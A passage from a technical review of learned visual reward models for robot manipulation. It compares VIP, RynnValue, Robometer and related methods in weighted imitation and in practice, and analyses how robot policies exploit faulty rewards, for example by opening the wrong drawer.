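Each recorded step had the usual exponential weight, e^(τ × reward). τ was 0.1 for three tasks and 1 for the drawer, where the larger value worked better. Ma and colleagues compared this weighting with unweighted imitation, and made the same comparison with R3M.

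| Encoder and weighting | Close drawer | Push bottle | Place melon | Fold towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIP, weighted by VIP's reward | 100% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| VIP, unweighted | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| R3M, weighted by R3M's reward | 80% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| R3M, unweighted | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned from the demonstrations, unweighted | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the reward, because both policies use the same encoder. Over the four tasks, the weighted policies succeeded in 34 of 40 attempts and the unweighted ones in 13.

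For the drawer, 20 of the 30 recordings were failures, so any score that favored the successes would help. Even R3M's weights raised success from 10% to 80%. For the other three tasks every recording was a success, so VIP's weights must have helped by emphasizing the more useful steps within good recordings. Folding a towel depends heavily on the moment when the gripper catches the edge, and VIP's weights raised success on that task by 70 percentage points. R3M's weights did not help with the towel or the melon.

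When the VIP-weighted policy failed with the melon, the gripper had still grasped it, while the other policies often pushed the melon against the rim of the plate. The VIP-weighted policy also tried again after failing to shut the drawer or catch the towel.

With 10 attempts per cell, a gap of 9 successes to 2 is convincing, but a gap of 9 to 7 could be chance. The published standard deviations describe the spread between single attempts, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

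Ma and colleagues also trained VIP from scratch on the robot demonstrations alone. That version never succeeded, and its movements nearly always triggered the arm's safety stop. Twenty short recordings were too few to learn the encoder, so some pretraining was necessary. The test doesn't show that the pretraining had to use videos of people, because every pretrained encoder they tested had learned from Ego4D.

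Bhateja and colleagues, who developed V-PTR, also tried weighting imitation by VIP's reward on a WidowX arm. The arm never opened the microwave and seldom swept the beans. They did not run unweighted imitation with VIP's encoder on these tasks, so it is unclear whether the weights helped or hurt. The tasks were hard for imitation in general. In a separate comparison, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations from written instructions succeeded once in 12 tries on one task and twice in 12 on the other.

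### Practicing with the reward

Verghese and Atkeson compared VIP with their own reward, which predicts how objects should move. The robot had to open a microwave, fold a square cloth into a triangle, and wipe coffee grounds off a counter into a bin with a folded towel. For each task they

1. trained a starting policy to imitate 10 demonstrations, then froze it;
2. trained a second network, by reinforcement learning, to add small corrections to the starting policy's movements;
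3. let the robot make 100 attempts, which took an hour to an hour and a half, and updated the second network after each one; and
4. tested the final policy 20 times.

They repeated steps 2 to 4 three times for each reward. The published figures are means and standard deviations, but the success rates of the three runs can be worked out from them, because each rate must be a multiple of 5% and only one set of three rates fits each mean and standard deviation.

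| Task | Starting policy | VIP's reward: mean | VIP's reward: runs | Motion prediction: mean | Motion prediction: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 60, 10, 0 | 76.7% | 100, 70, 60 |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 25, 0, 0 | 73.3% | 80, 75, 65 |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 21.7% | 30, 25, 10 | 56.7% | 70, 55, 45 |

Eight of the nine runs with VIP's reward ended with a lower success rate than the starting policy, and in three of them the robot could no longer do the task at all. All nine runs with motion prediction ended with a higher success rate than the starting policy, although the weakest run on the counter beat it by only one success in 20. During training with VIP's reward on the microwave, the success rate sometimes rose quickly and then fell just as quickly.

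VIP did better in simulation. In FrankaKitchen, it matched both motion prediction and a hand-written dense reward at opening a cabinet, but it learned more slowly at opening a microwave, where motion prediction stayed close to the hand-written reward. These policies started from 20 demonstrations and trained for 300,000 steps, compared with about 15,000 steps on the real arm. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that more data makes up for some of VIP's errors. Their simulation plots show the best policy so far at each point in training, so they hide any later decline, while their hardware figures come from the final policy.

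They also ran RoboReward on the simulated microwave. Its single score per attempt was a better training signal than the sparse reward for success, but worse than any of the dense rewards, including VIP.

The comparison favors motion prediction because Verghese and Atkeson were testing their own method and trained it separately for each task, whereas VIP had to judge all three tasks without further training. They acknowledge the difference in training. The hardware test also had no sparse-reward condition, so it doesn't show how much the robot would have improved if someone had marked each success instead.

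In early experiments by Sermanet and colleagues, robot arms learned to open a door and to pour beads in about 100 attempts each, using a reward built from footage of that task alone. In these few cases, practice on a real robot worked with a human-video reward made for the task and mostly failed with a general one.

### Why weighting tolerates a rough score

A weighted imitation policy can only choose among the movements in its recordings. For a given camera image, training pushes the policy toward

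share of a movement ∝ (its share in the recordings) × e^(τ × reward).

Suppose 20 recordings contain the same view of the gripper at the microwave handle. In 18 of them the gripper closes next, and in the other two it drifts past. Suppose the reward is wrong, giving 2 for drifting past and 1 for closing. With τ = 0.1 the weights are 1.22 and 1.11, so drifting past rises from 10% of the policy's movements to 11%. With τ = 1 it rises to 23%, so the policy still usually closes the gripper in both cases. A movement that appears in none of the recordings has a share of zero, and no reward can raise it.

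A robot that learns by practice loses this protection. A policy that maximizes the same faulty reward would always drift past the handle, because that movement scores 2 rather than 1. If the robot found a third movement that scored 5, it would switch to that, even if the movement had nothing to do with the door. In one run with the cloth, for example, VIP's reward taught the arm to skip the first grasp.

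Verghese and Atkeson limited how far the policy could stray by capping the size of the corrections and drawing half of each training batch from the demonstrations. VIP's reward still spoiled a working policy.

Practice also produces more failures for the reward to score. The starting policies failed in 55% to 60% of attempts, whereas three of the four tasks in VIP's imitation test had only successful recordings. VIP learned almost entirely from successes, and it gave some reward to an attempt in which the gripper missed the microwave handle. The robot's value function learns from these rewards, so the error also affects its estimates for earlier steps. With only 100 attempts, the robot has little chance to correct it.

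This explanation fits the results, but the two tests also differed in their tasks, number of demonstrations, camera position and learning algorithm. Neither team used VIP's reward in both ways on the same robot. The microwave result on the WidowX shows that weighting doesn't guarantee success. Weighting limits the damage a bad reward can do, but a robot can't use it to learn a skill that the recordings lack.

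### A learned score on top of a human success label

RynnValue, a mixed-corpus model, is a useful comparison because Huang and colleagues used it both on recordings and in practice. They did not let it decide whether the robot had succeeded. A person did that, and the reward for each stretch of movement was −1 until success, plus a shaping term:

0.1 × (γ × next potential − current potential),

where the potential is minus the number of seconds that RynnValue predicts are left. In practice each stretch lasted one second, with γ = 0.99. If the predicted time falls from 12 seconds to 11, the reward is −0.89. If it jumps from 12 to 17 because the robot has dropped something, the reward is −1.48. Because of the shaping theorem, wrong predictions should not change which policy is best.

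The four tasks were putting two pieces of bread in a basket, moving a steak from a pan to a plate with a spatula, putting a box in a drawer and closing it, and moving a box with both arms. All policies started from π₀.₅, a large pretrained robot policy. None of the tasks, objects or scenes appeared in RynnValue's training data.

| Training signal | Bread | Steak | Drawer | Two-armed transfer | Average |
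|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings: RynnValue and success label | 100% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Recordings: Robometer and success label | 80% | 80% | 50% | 45% | 63.8% |
| Recordings: success label only | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Recordings: plain imitation | 70% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Practice: RynnValue and success label | 45% | 75% | 70% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Practice: Robometer and success label | 35% | 45% | 65% | 65% | 52.5% |
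| Practice: success label only | 40% | 45% | 40% | 70% | 48.8% |

The paper's abstract reports an increase in success from 52.5% to 72.5% in practice and from 63.8% to 82.5% on recordings. The lower figures are the success rates with Robometer's reward, not the policy's success rates before training.

The learned rewards made a large difference in training on recordings. Because 398 of the 410 recordings were successes, the success label hardly distinguished between them, and training on it did no better than plain imitation. As in VIP's test, the learned rewards helped by separating useful steps from less useful ones within successful recordings.

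The gain from practice is harder to judge. The robot made 60 attempts per task, starting from a plain imitation policy for the bread and steak and from the policy trained with Robometer on recordings for the other two. In every task except the drawer, objects started in fixed positions in the tests of training on recordings but in varying positions in the tests of practice. Success on the bread task fell from 70% before practice to 45% after it, but the second test was harder. Only the drawer task, which kept its fixed layout, allows a direct comparison. Its starting policy succeeded 50% of the time, and after practice the rate was 70% with RynnValue, 65% with Robometer and 40% with the success label alone. With 20 trials each, those changes could be due to chance.

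On the two-armed transfer, the policy succeeded in 45% of fixed-position trials before practice. Practice with RynnValue raised its success rate to 100% with varied positions, while practice with the success label alone reached 70%.

Neither RynnValue's reward nor Robometer's made the robot's performance collapse the way VIP's had. The success label may be the reason, but both models were also trained on a lot of robot footage, while VIP was trained on none.

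Huang and colleagues also used RynnValue to filter recordings for a single policy trained on all four tasks, keeping only the moments followed by predicted progress. Average success rose from 35% to 42.5%, but success on the drawer task fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the side camera couldn't show whether the gripper held the box securely, so the filter may have discarded steps that the task needs. Filtering is harsher than weighting because it removes steps entirely.

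In a final test, a frozen policy proposed four movements at a time, and the robot carried out the one that scored best. Across two tasks, it succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 67.5% for the policy alone and 72.5% when Robometer scored the movements. With 20 trials per task, these rates are 32, 27 and 29 successes out of 40, so the differences may be due to chance. Each choice took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for the policy alone. Each movement lasted only half a second, so the robot spent most of its time waiting.

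### Human video without a human-video reward

V-PTR provides some of the strongest evidence that human video helps a real robot, although its rewards came from robot recordings. The advantage described earlier held when Bhateja and colleagues specified the tasks in words. Over six tasks, V-PTR succeeded in 44 of 72 attempts, compared with 21 for the same robot training without human video. With unfamiliar target objects, it succeeded in only 3 of 9 attempts, and in 1 of 9 without the video. All the methods Bhateja and colleagues tried, including V-PTR, were sensitive to changes in table height, camera angle and the robot's configuration.

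DVD, also a mixed-corpus model, came closest to learning a task from a single video of a person. Its best version succeeded in about two thirds of the real-robot trials described earlier. Chen and colleagues gave it no robot demonstrations in the test scene, but it had learned from 80 robot recordings of each of two tasks in another scene. They describe the tasks as coarse and leave precise manipulation to future work.

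### Gaps in the record

The best result for each reward comes from the team that built it. Two other teams tested VIP's reward on a real robot, and it did badly both times, but each team was comparing it with its own method. A team usually spends more effort on its own method. Ma and colleagues, for example, adjusted τ for the drawer task, and other users of VIP's reward may not have found the settings that suit it.

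Verghese and Atkeson are also the only ones in this group to report repeated training runs on hardware. Their three runs with VIP's reward on the microwave task ended at 60%, 10% and 0% success, despite using the same starting policy and number of attempts. A single run could therefore have made the reward look helpful or useless. The other studies report one success rate per task and method, so their smaller differences deserve little weight.

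The tasks are short. VIP's demonstrations lasted two seconds, the attempts in Verghese and Atkeson's experiment averaged about 15 seconds, and RynnValue's attempts were limited to a minute. The longer real-robot tasks described earlier, such as folding a shirt, used rewards learned mainly from robot recordings. The tests of human-video rewards therefore don't show whether such a reward can guide a robot through a job with many steps, where an early mistake may not matter until much later.

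Almost every policy also started from 10 to about 100 demonstrations of its own task. Verghese and Atkeson's robot could already do each task in at least 40% of attempts before the reward was used. The main exception is the pouring arm of Sermanet and colleagues, which began with random movements, though its reward model had been trained partly on robot footage. People also reset the scene between RynnValue's practice attempts and marked each success by hand, so the robot still needed a human observer.

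## Why do learned rewards credit behavior that only looks right?

In one microwave attempt that Verghese and Atkeson recorded, the gripper missed the handle and the arm pulled back anyway. The door stayed shut, but VIP still gave the attempt some reward. The motion prediction reward was zero because the microwave never moved.

The mistake carried over into what the robot learned. After 100 practice attempts with each reward, Verghese and Atkeson plotted the robot's value estimates for this attempt and for a successful one. Both rewards led to sensible estimates for the successful attempt. In the failed attempt, the estimates learned from motion prediction dropped when the gripper missed, while those learned from VIP stayed moderate to the end and didn't show where the attempt failed. Two episodes can't show how often this happens, but Verghese and Atkeson believe it is probably why practice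 with VIP's reward made their robot worse.

*False credit* is a high score given to an execution that did not fulfil the task. Liang and colleagues count a failure as receiving false credit if its final score is at least the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. If three completed attempts end at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a failure that ends at 0.82 receives false credit and one that ends at 0.6 does not. The missed handle might not score high enough to meet this standard, but smaller amounts of undeserved reward can still mislead a policy that accumulates reward.

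### What successful videos leave undecided

Suppose a model scores the pulling stage of the task from two quantities, the hand's position h and the door's angle a, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a successful video they rise together, along with the progress label. Any score of the form

S = w · h + (1 − w) · a

then fits every training video perfectly, whatever the value of w. When the gripper misses the handle and the arm pulls back, h reaches 1 while a stays at 0, so the score is w. A model with w = 0.9 gives the failure 90% of the full score, and no successful video would reveal the problem. A single recording of a missed handle, with a label of 0, would force w to 0.

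A real network can use far more than two cues. The hand is an easy one because it is large in the image and moves throughout the task. Elapsed time is another, so ReWiND and RynnValue had to stop their models from counting frames.

Even after training on many different tasks, a learned reward can credit a failed attempt. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adapt2Reward* that a model trained on captioned human videos can distinguish closing a drawer from opening one, yet may not detect that the drawer is still partly open or has slid open again. The negative examples in such training show a different task, so the model only has to recognize the kind of action.

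Training on robot data does not guarantee better judgment either. *RoboReward* documents errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that Google DeepMind trained on robot data and designed partly to estimate progress. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a recording in which the robot failed to grasp a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed. It also gave 5 to a recording that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, but only 2 to one in which the robot opened the drawer.

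### The arm outweighs the object

VIP compares whole images, so everything in the picture, including the robot, contributes to the distance from the goal. In the cloth-folding task, the goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. In the run where the arm skipped the first grasp, it moved straight to the opposite corner and stopped, with the cloth still flat. Verghese and Atkeson conclude that the reward had tracked the robot's position instead of the folded cloth.

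For example, suppose the starting embedding differs from the goal embedding by 3 in an entry for the arm's pose and by 1 in an entry for the cloth's shape. The distance between them is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. Moving the arm into its final pose without touching the cloth cuts the distance to 1, which earns 68% of the reward for the whole task. Folding the cloth and then returning the arm to its starting pose leaves a distance of 3, which earns 5%.

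*ROLL* (2020) describes the same fault in rewards for robots that learn from their own camera images without human video. Earlier methods compressed the entire image, arm included, into a list of numbers and computed the reward from that list, so the arm's position distorted the reward. HOLD's reward had the same fault in the puck-pushing task.

Cutting the arm out of the image creates a new problem, because the arm often covers the object at the moment that matters. *ROLL* performed poorly when it only segmented out the target object and something blocked the view. It needed an added network with memory, trained to cope with hidden objects.

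### Different bodies, cameras and rooms

The embodiment gap can lower the score of a good robot attempt. It can also make a bad attempt score higher than a good one, because the score depends partly on differences that have nothing to do with the task.

In *GORDON*, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) tested how color alone affects learned rewards. They changed the colors of the scene and objects in recordings of a simulated robot putting shoes in a box, without changing the reward models. They then divided the average total reward for successful attempts by the average total for failures. Because all the rewards were negative distances, a ratio below 1 means that successes scored better. XIRL, which scores raw images, had a ratio of 0.90 with the original colors and 1.76 with the new ones, so the color change made failures score better than successes.

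XIRL learned here from 25 demonstrations by the simulated robot, so the size of the effect may differ for a model trained on thousands of human videos with varied colors. But moving from a person's kitchen to a robot laboratory also changes the hands, the camera angle and the room.

*Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos* (2023) tries to remove the most obvious difference between human and robot videos, which is how the hand and gripper look. It describes a progress model trained on EPIC-KITCHENS clips to predict 0 at the start of a clip and 1 at the end. One version paints the human hand or robot gripper out of the image and marks its highest point with a green dot, so that the two look alike to the network. However, the test measured how well the scores followed the order of frames in robot trajectories. An arm that misses a handle and pulls back also moves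 through its poses in order, so a model could do well on this test and still credit a failed attempt.

### What the camera can't show

Some failures don't show up on video. If the robot's arm blocks the view of a drawer, the last frame may look the same whether the drawer is shut or slightly open. Liang and colleagues labeled 1,117 videos of real robots by whether the camera showed enough to judge the task. Most showed enough, but about a third showed only part of the evidence, and a few showed too little.

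None of the 27 evaluators tested had an output for insufficient evidence. Most of those that compared pairs of frames reported progress even on videos with no evidence about the task. VIP and HOLD, which learned from videos of people, also lack such an output, because they always return a number, either an embedding distance or a count of frames.

### Three reward models against human judges

Individual cases show that false credit happens, but not whether reward models generally agree with people. In their International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgments of real robot attempts. The models were ReWiND, which they trained on robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment; GVL, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as its VLM; and Robo-Dopamine, a mixed-corpus model.

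The attempts came from RoboArena, where evaluators give different policies the same instruction and similar starting conditions, then score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues took every pair of attempts at the same task that received different scores and checked whether the model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluators. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Type of task | Share of pairs in the human order, across the three models |
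|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard | 0.52 to 0.62 |

Two failures show what the models missed. In one, recorded on the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, yet all three models gave high scores. In the other, a robot had to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate. Nuts spilled outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising during the spill. A person would give both robots credit for moving the right objects to roughly the right places, but the instruction about the bowl made the collision a failure.

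The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of false credit than these cases because they also count good attempts that a model scored too low. The scoring method may also add errors. Tian and colleagues summed a model's scores over each video, which can favor a slow failure over a quick success if the videos differ in length. A score that stalls at 0.4 for 300 frames sums to 120, while one that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 in 100 frames sums to about 50.

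None of the three is a reward learned from human video, so the figures can't be applied to VIP or HOLD. But the explanation that Tian and colleagues propose, too few failures in the training data, does carry over, because the large collections of human video also contain few failures. Closing the gap between human hands and grippers would not be enough to prevent such errors, since ReWiND made them even though its training videos showed robots.

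Tian and colleagues consider the objection that the real problem is missing information, such as force, touch and sound. They reply that people judge these attempts accurately without it. That answers the objection about force and touch, but perhaps not the one about camera views, since an evaluator standing near the robot could look at the plate from any side.

### Training and prompting with failures

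If successful videos leave the choice of cue open, the direct remedy is to add failures. Tian and colleagues tested this with GVL, which can take examples in its prompt without any retraining. They tried three kinds of example for each task:

- **Written descriptions.** A language model condensed the evaluators' comments into common failures, such as reaching the object but not releasing it. This made little or no difference.
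- **Descriptions with images from failed attempts.** Agreement with people improved by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures such as a missed grasp are easy to see.
- **Descriptions, images and a score for every moment of the failure.** Agreement improved by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one recording, only this version lowered the score sharply when the robot dropped a wiper.

Nobody had labeled the failures moment by moment, so the scores in the third version came from GVL itself. For each pair of attempts, Tian and colleagues queried GVL 10 times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair the same way the human had. They then used the scores for the worse attempt as the example.

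The improvement is modest. GVL started at 0.62 at most on tool use, so a gain of 10 percentage points would still leave more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The examples also came from the same tasks that the model then judged, and a robot with a new task would have none until it had failed at that task.

Yang and colleagues tested whether training on failures at some tasks helps a model judge other tasks. Their reward model, Adapt2Reward, starts from a network pretrained on 17 million captioned images and videos. They then trained it further on human videos from Something-Something and 560 simulated robot videos per task, some successful and some failed.

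A simple way to use the failures is to train the model to output 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Yang and colleagues found that this generalized poorly, and that the model gave high rewards to failed attempts at a task missing from training. They suspected it had learned to favor the particular successes it trained on. Adapt2Reward instead sorts the failures at each task into three groups of similar videos, and re-sorts them after every pass through the data. Each group gets a *failure prompt*, a short list of learned numbers placed before the instruction. The instruction "closing drawer" then has a plain version and three failure versions.

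Write v for the embedding of a failed video, t for the plain instruction, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the failure versions. If the video belongs to group 1, training raises the fraction

e^(v·f₁/τ) / ( e^(v·t/τ) + e^(v·f₁/τ) + e^(v·f₂/τ) + e^(v·f₃/τ) ),

where τ controls how sharply the fraction responds to differences. Suppose the four exponentials in the denominator are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The fraction is 2/8, and training can raise it by moving the video toward its own failure version or away from the plain instruction. A similar loss keeps successful videos away from all the failure versions. To score an attempt, the model measures how well the video matches the plain instruction.

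The main test used four simulated tasks, such as closing a drawer and turning a faucet, for which the model had no robot videos. The robot videos showed three other tasks, and the planner worked much like DVD's.

| Training videos | DVD | LIV, fine-tuned | Adapt2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 19.0% | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Robot, plus human videos of 3 tasks | 28.3% | 36.3% | 44.7% |
| Robot, plus human videos of 6 tasks | 31.9% | 38.8% | 69.3% |
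| Robot, plus human videos of 9 tasks | 40.1% | 39.0% | 67.0% |

With robot videos alone, Adapt2Reward did only about two points better than LIV, which trained on no failures. Its advantage became large when both models also had human videos of six tasks. Failures at three tasks therefore seem to have helped on new tasks mainly when combined with varied examples of success. The networks also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the failures. In a separate ablation that does isolate it, both the failures and the failure prompts raised success. Combining failures from random movement with near misses worked better than using either alone.

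Adapt2Reward's remaining weakness was clutter. In another simulator, adding distracting objects cut its success at pushing a box onto a book by 32 percentage points, compared with 52 points for Concept2Robot's classifier. Yang and colleagues did not test Adapt2Reward on a real robot.

The kinds of failure in the training data also limit what a model can learn. Failures are often manufactured by pairing a recording with the wrong instruction, which Liang and colleagues note teaches a model to recognize when a robot is doing the wrong task. But a robot that puts the cup on the wrong shelf is doing the right task with one spatial relation wrong. Real failures cover such cases better, and the robot dataset RoboMIND includes about 5,000 of them with their causes labeled.

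### Scoring the object instead of the image

Another remedy removes the misleading cue from the model's input. The motion prediction reward does this by tracking points on the microwave, and Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, use a similar idea with a single human video. Their robot has a four-fingered hand. It starts by replaying the person's recorded fingertip positions, which mostly fails, and then learns corrections by trial and error. Comparing images of the two hands gave no useful reward because they look so different, so the reward compares how far the object has moved since the start:

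reward = −‖movement in the robot's video − movement in the person's video‖.

A reward can compare how far the robot has moved an object with how far a person had moved it by the same moment in a video. If the person has slid a card 40 pixels to the right and the robot has slid it 10, the reward is −30. A robot hand that makes the right gesture above the card without moving it earns −40. With about an hour of practice per task, the robot learned to open a music box and slide a card off a table, among other tasks. On three tasks, this object reward led to 2.1 times better performance than common alternatives. The person performed each task in the robot's own workspace, which removed the differences in camera and background that a reward trained on internet video would face.

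Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, trained a reward on more varied videos of people. A detector draws a box around each object, and the network receives only the corners of the boxes and the distances between them, not textures or colors. Policies trained on this reward in simulation worked on a real arm, and in a pushing task they did better than policies trained on a hand-written reward.

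These scores depend on which object the detector follows. If it follows the wrong cup, the robot is rewarded for moving that cup. In the *CriticHack* (2026) experiments, such wrong-object failures became more frequent as policies trained on a learned reward. Boxes also leave out details that determine whether some tasks succeed. For example, the boxes around a red cup and a plate are the same whether the nuts land on the plate or beside it.

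Leaving out the robot does not always help. When Protopapa and colleagues removed it from the boxes that Kumar's method uses, the ratio between successes and failures rose from 0.79 to 0.88, so the method separated them less well. In their own method, GORDON, which also gives extra weight to objects that have moved, removing the robot improved the ratio from 0.76 to 0.63. Neither method's ratio changed when the colors did, as expected, since the simulator supplied the object positions directly.

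Even a good object score can be imprecise near the goal. A shoe resting on the rim of a box is close to its final position, but the task isn't done. When Protopapa and colleagues trained policies on GORDON's distance alone, the simulated robot opened the box in 86% of trials but placed the first shoe in only 2.5%. They then added a classifier that gives a bonus when the scene looks finished, and the robot completed the whole task in 81.5% of trials. The classifier's negative examples were earlier frames of successful demonstrations, so none showed a shoe dropped beside the box.

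## What happens when a policy is optimized hard against a learned visual reward?

A reward model that mistakenly rewards a few failures does limited harm when it scores existing recordings. But when a policy trains on the model's scores, a failure becomes more common if it scores nearly as high as success and is easier to carry out. This is called *exploitation*, where the policy raises its learned reward through behavior that doesn't complete the task.

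### When the learned score is the only reward

Potential-based shaping does not protect against errors in the learned score here. It preserves the best policy for an underlying reward, which in RynnValue's tests included a person's success label. A robot that practices with VIP's reward alone has no such label. Its underlying reward is the learned score S, apart from a scale factor, so the best policy is the one that keeps S highest over time, even where S is wrong.

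In the invented cloth example from the previous section, the starting image is 3.16 from the goal image. Suppose the arm can take a shortcut, moving the empty gripper to its final pose in 20 steps, which cuts the distance to 1. Folding the cloth takes 100 steps and cuts the distance to 0, with nearly all of the decrease at the end. At γ = 0.99, the shortcut's return is about 0.99²⁰ × 2.16 = 1.77, and the fold's is about 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 3.16 = 1.16. The shortcut has the higher return because its reward comes sooner, even though the score ranks the two final images correctly. Going back to fold the cloth afterward would lower the return, because leaving the final pose loses the 1.77 and finishing the fold 100 steps later adds only 0.95.

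Verghese and Atkeson saw the same kind of shortcut on their real robot when VIP's reward led the arm to skip the first grasp of the cloth.

### More search finds more errors

The same effect appears in planning, without any training. In VIP's simulated kitchen, a larger planning budget raised VIP's success rate to 44%, but the strongest rival encoders, R3M and a network trained on ImageNet photographs, often did worse with it. Ma and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, another name for exploitation. Another encoder trained on Ego4D, a masked autoencoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, also improved with a larger budget but stayed far below VIP.

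A larger budget can hurt because the planner averages the candidate sequences with weights that rise steeply with their scores, so the few highest-scoring ones largely decide the movement. Suppose one random sequence in 100 ends in an image that scores higher than real progress would. The chance of sampling at least one such sequence is 28% with 32 candidates and 72% with 128. A larger budget also makes rare good plans more likely to appear, so it helps if the highest scores go to real progress and hurts if they go to mistakes.

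VIP's rewards were good enough for the larger budget to help. But when Ma and colleagues compared them with the simulator's hand-written rewards on the planner's own trajectories, they found movements that VIP scored high and the hand-written rewards scored low. They found many more such movements with R3M.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Success can also rise while exploitation gets worse. In the main experiment of *CriticHack*, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The researchers took both outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never received.

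The researchers started with a policy trained only on demonstrations, then trained it for 5,040 attempts on one reward at a time and tested the result on 512 fixed starting conditions. The control was a true reward, the share of the required 54 mm that the middle drawer had opened. For Robometer, a VLM reward model trained on robot recordings, the reward was the model's estimate, at the end of each attempt, of the probability that the robot had succeeded. A further test used the recipe that Robometer's developers recommend for online training. RoboReward, also trained on robot recordings, graded whole attempts.

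| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer, developers' recipe | 22.9% | 25.2% | not tested | not tested |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
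| Robometer on re-rendered frames (explained below) | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points, from 17% to 27%, but it also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have had no reason to stop training. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in five runs with Robometer, compared with changes of −0.4 to +4.1 points in five runs with the true reward. Three more runs of each on a second machine gave the same pattern.

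The researchers moved the trained policies to a real Franka arm and a matching cabinet without further training. They ran 120 attempts per row of the table, spread over three training runs for each reward. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the true reward, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The difference in success was small enough to be chance.

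The developers' recipe has an additional weakness, because the robot can avoid penalties by triggering the success detector early. Each step earns −1 plus Robometer's progress estimate, and the attempt ends once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. The per-step penalty is usually added to stop a robot from stalling to collect reward. In a set of 4,464 drawer attempts, the detector fired on 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. It fired on average at step 236 of 300 for the failures and step 295 for the successes, so opening the wrong drawer spared the robot about 59 steps of penalties.

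### Which outcomes grow

Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures on the starting policy's attempts, so it may seem odd that training on it produced more of both. The explanation comes from a common way of keeping training stable, which is to penalize distance from the starting policy. Write p₀(τ) for the probability that the starting policy produces a particular attempt τ, and r(τ) for the reward of that attempt. Training then looks for the distribution p that maximizes

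E_p[r(τ)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where β is the price of moving away from p₀. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total, which requires r(τ) − β ln(p(τ)/p₀(τ)) to be the same for every attempt. Solving for p gives

p*(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

This applies the exponential weighting from VIP's imitation test to whole attempts instead of single steps. Suppose β = 0.5 and the starting policy's attempts fall into three groups, with all attempts in a group sharing the same score.

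| Outcome | Share before | Score r | exp(r/0.5) | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 46% |

Success has the highest score, but the wrong-drawer outcome still becomes 9 percentage points more common. Both increases come from the 69% of attempts in which the robot achieves little. As long as training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average score of the outcomes it can replace. That average is 0.35 here, well below the 0.65 for the wrong drawer.

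Harder optimization, meaning a smaller β, gives more weight to the highest-scoring attempts. At β = 0.02, 94% of attempts in the example would succeed and 6% would go to the wrong drawer. But if the wrong drawer scored 0.75 instead of 0.65, 91% of attempts would go to it at the same β, and only 9% would succeed. At β = 0.5, the same faulty reward would have raised success from 17% to 29%, so the early results would have looked encouraging.

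*CriticHack* reports this collapse in a smaller experiment. The drawer policy is a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into movements. The experiment kept that network frozen and trained only a selector that picks one of 24 fixed noise patterns. In two runs with one training algorithm, training on the learned reward raised wrong-object failures from 22 to 107 of 128 attempts and reduced successes from 22 to 8. Selectors trained on the true reward with the same algorithm succeeded 112 times.

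The formula only reweights attempts the starting policy already makes, while full training also creates new ones. When the researchers set β to match the reward gain from training with Robometer, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failure by 7.2. Over all eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

### Why the accuracy test missed it

Robometer would also have passed a standard accuracy test. The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. In 352 of the 424 failures the robot had opened neither drawer far enough to count, and against these the AUROC was 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-object failures it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing. The overall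 figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

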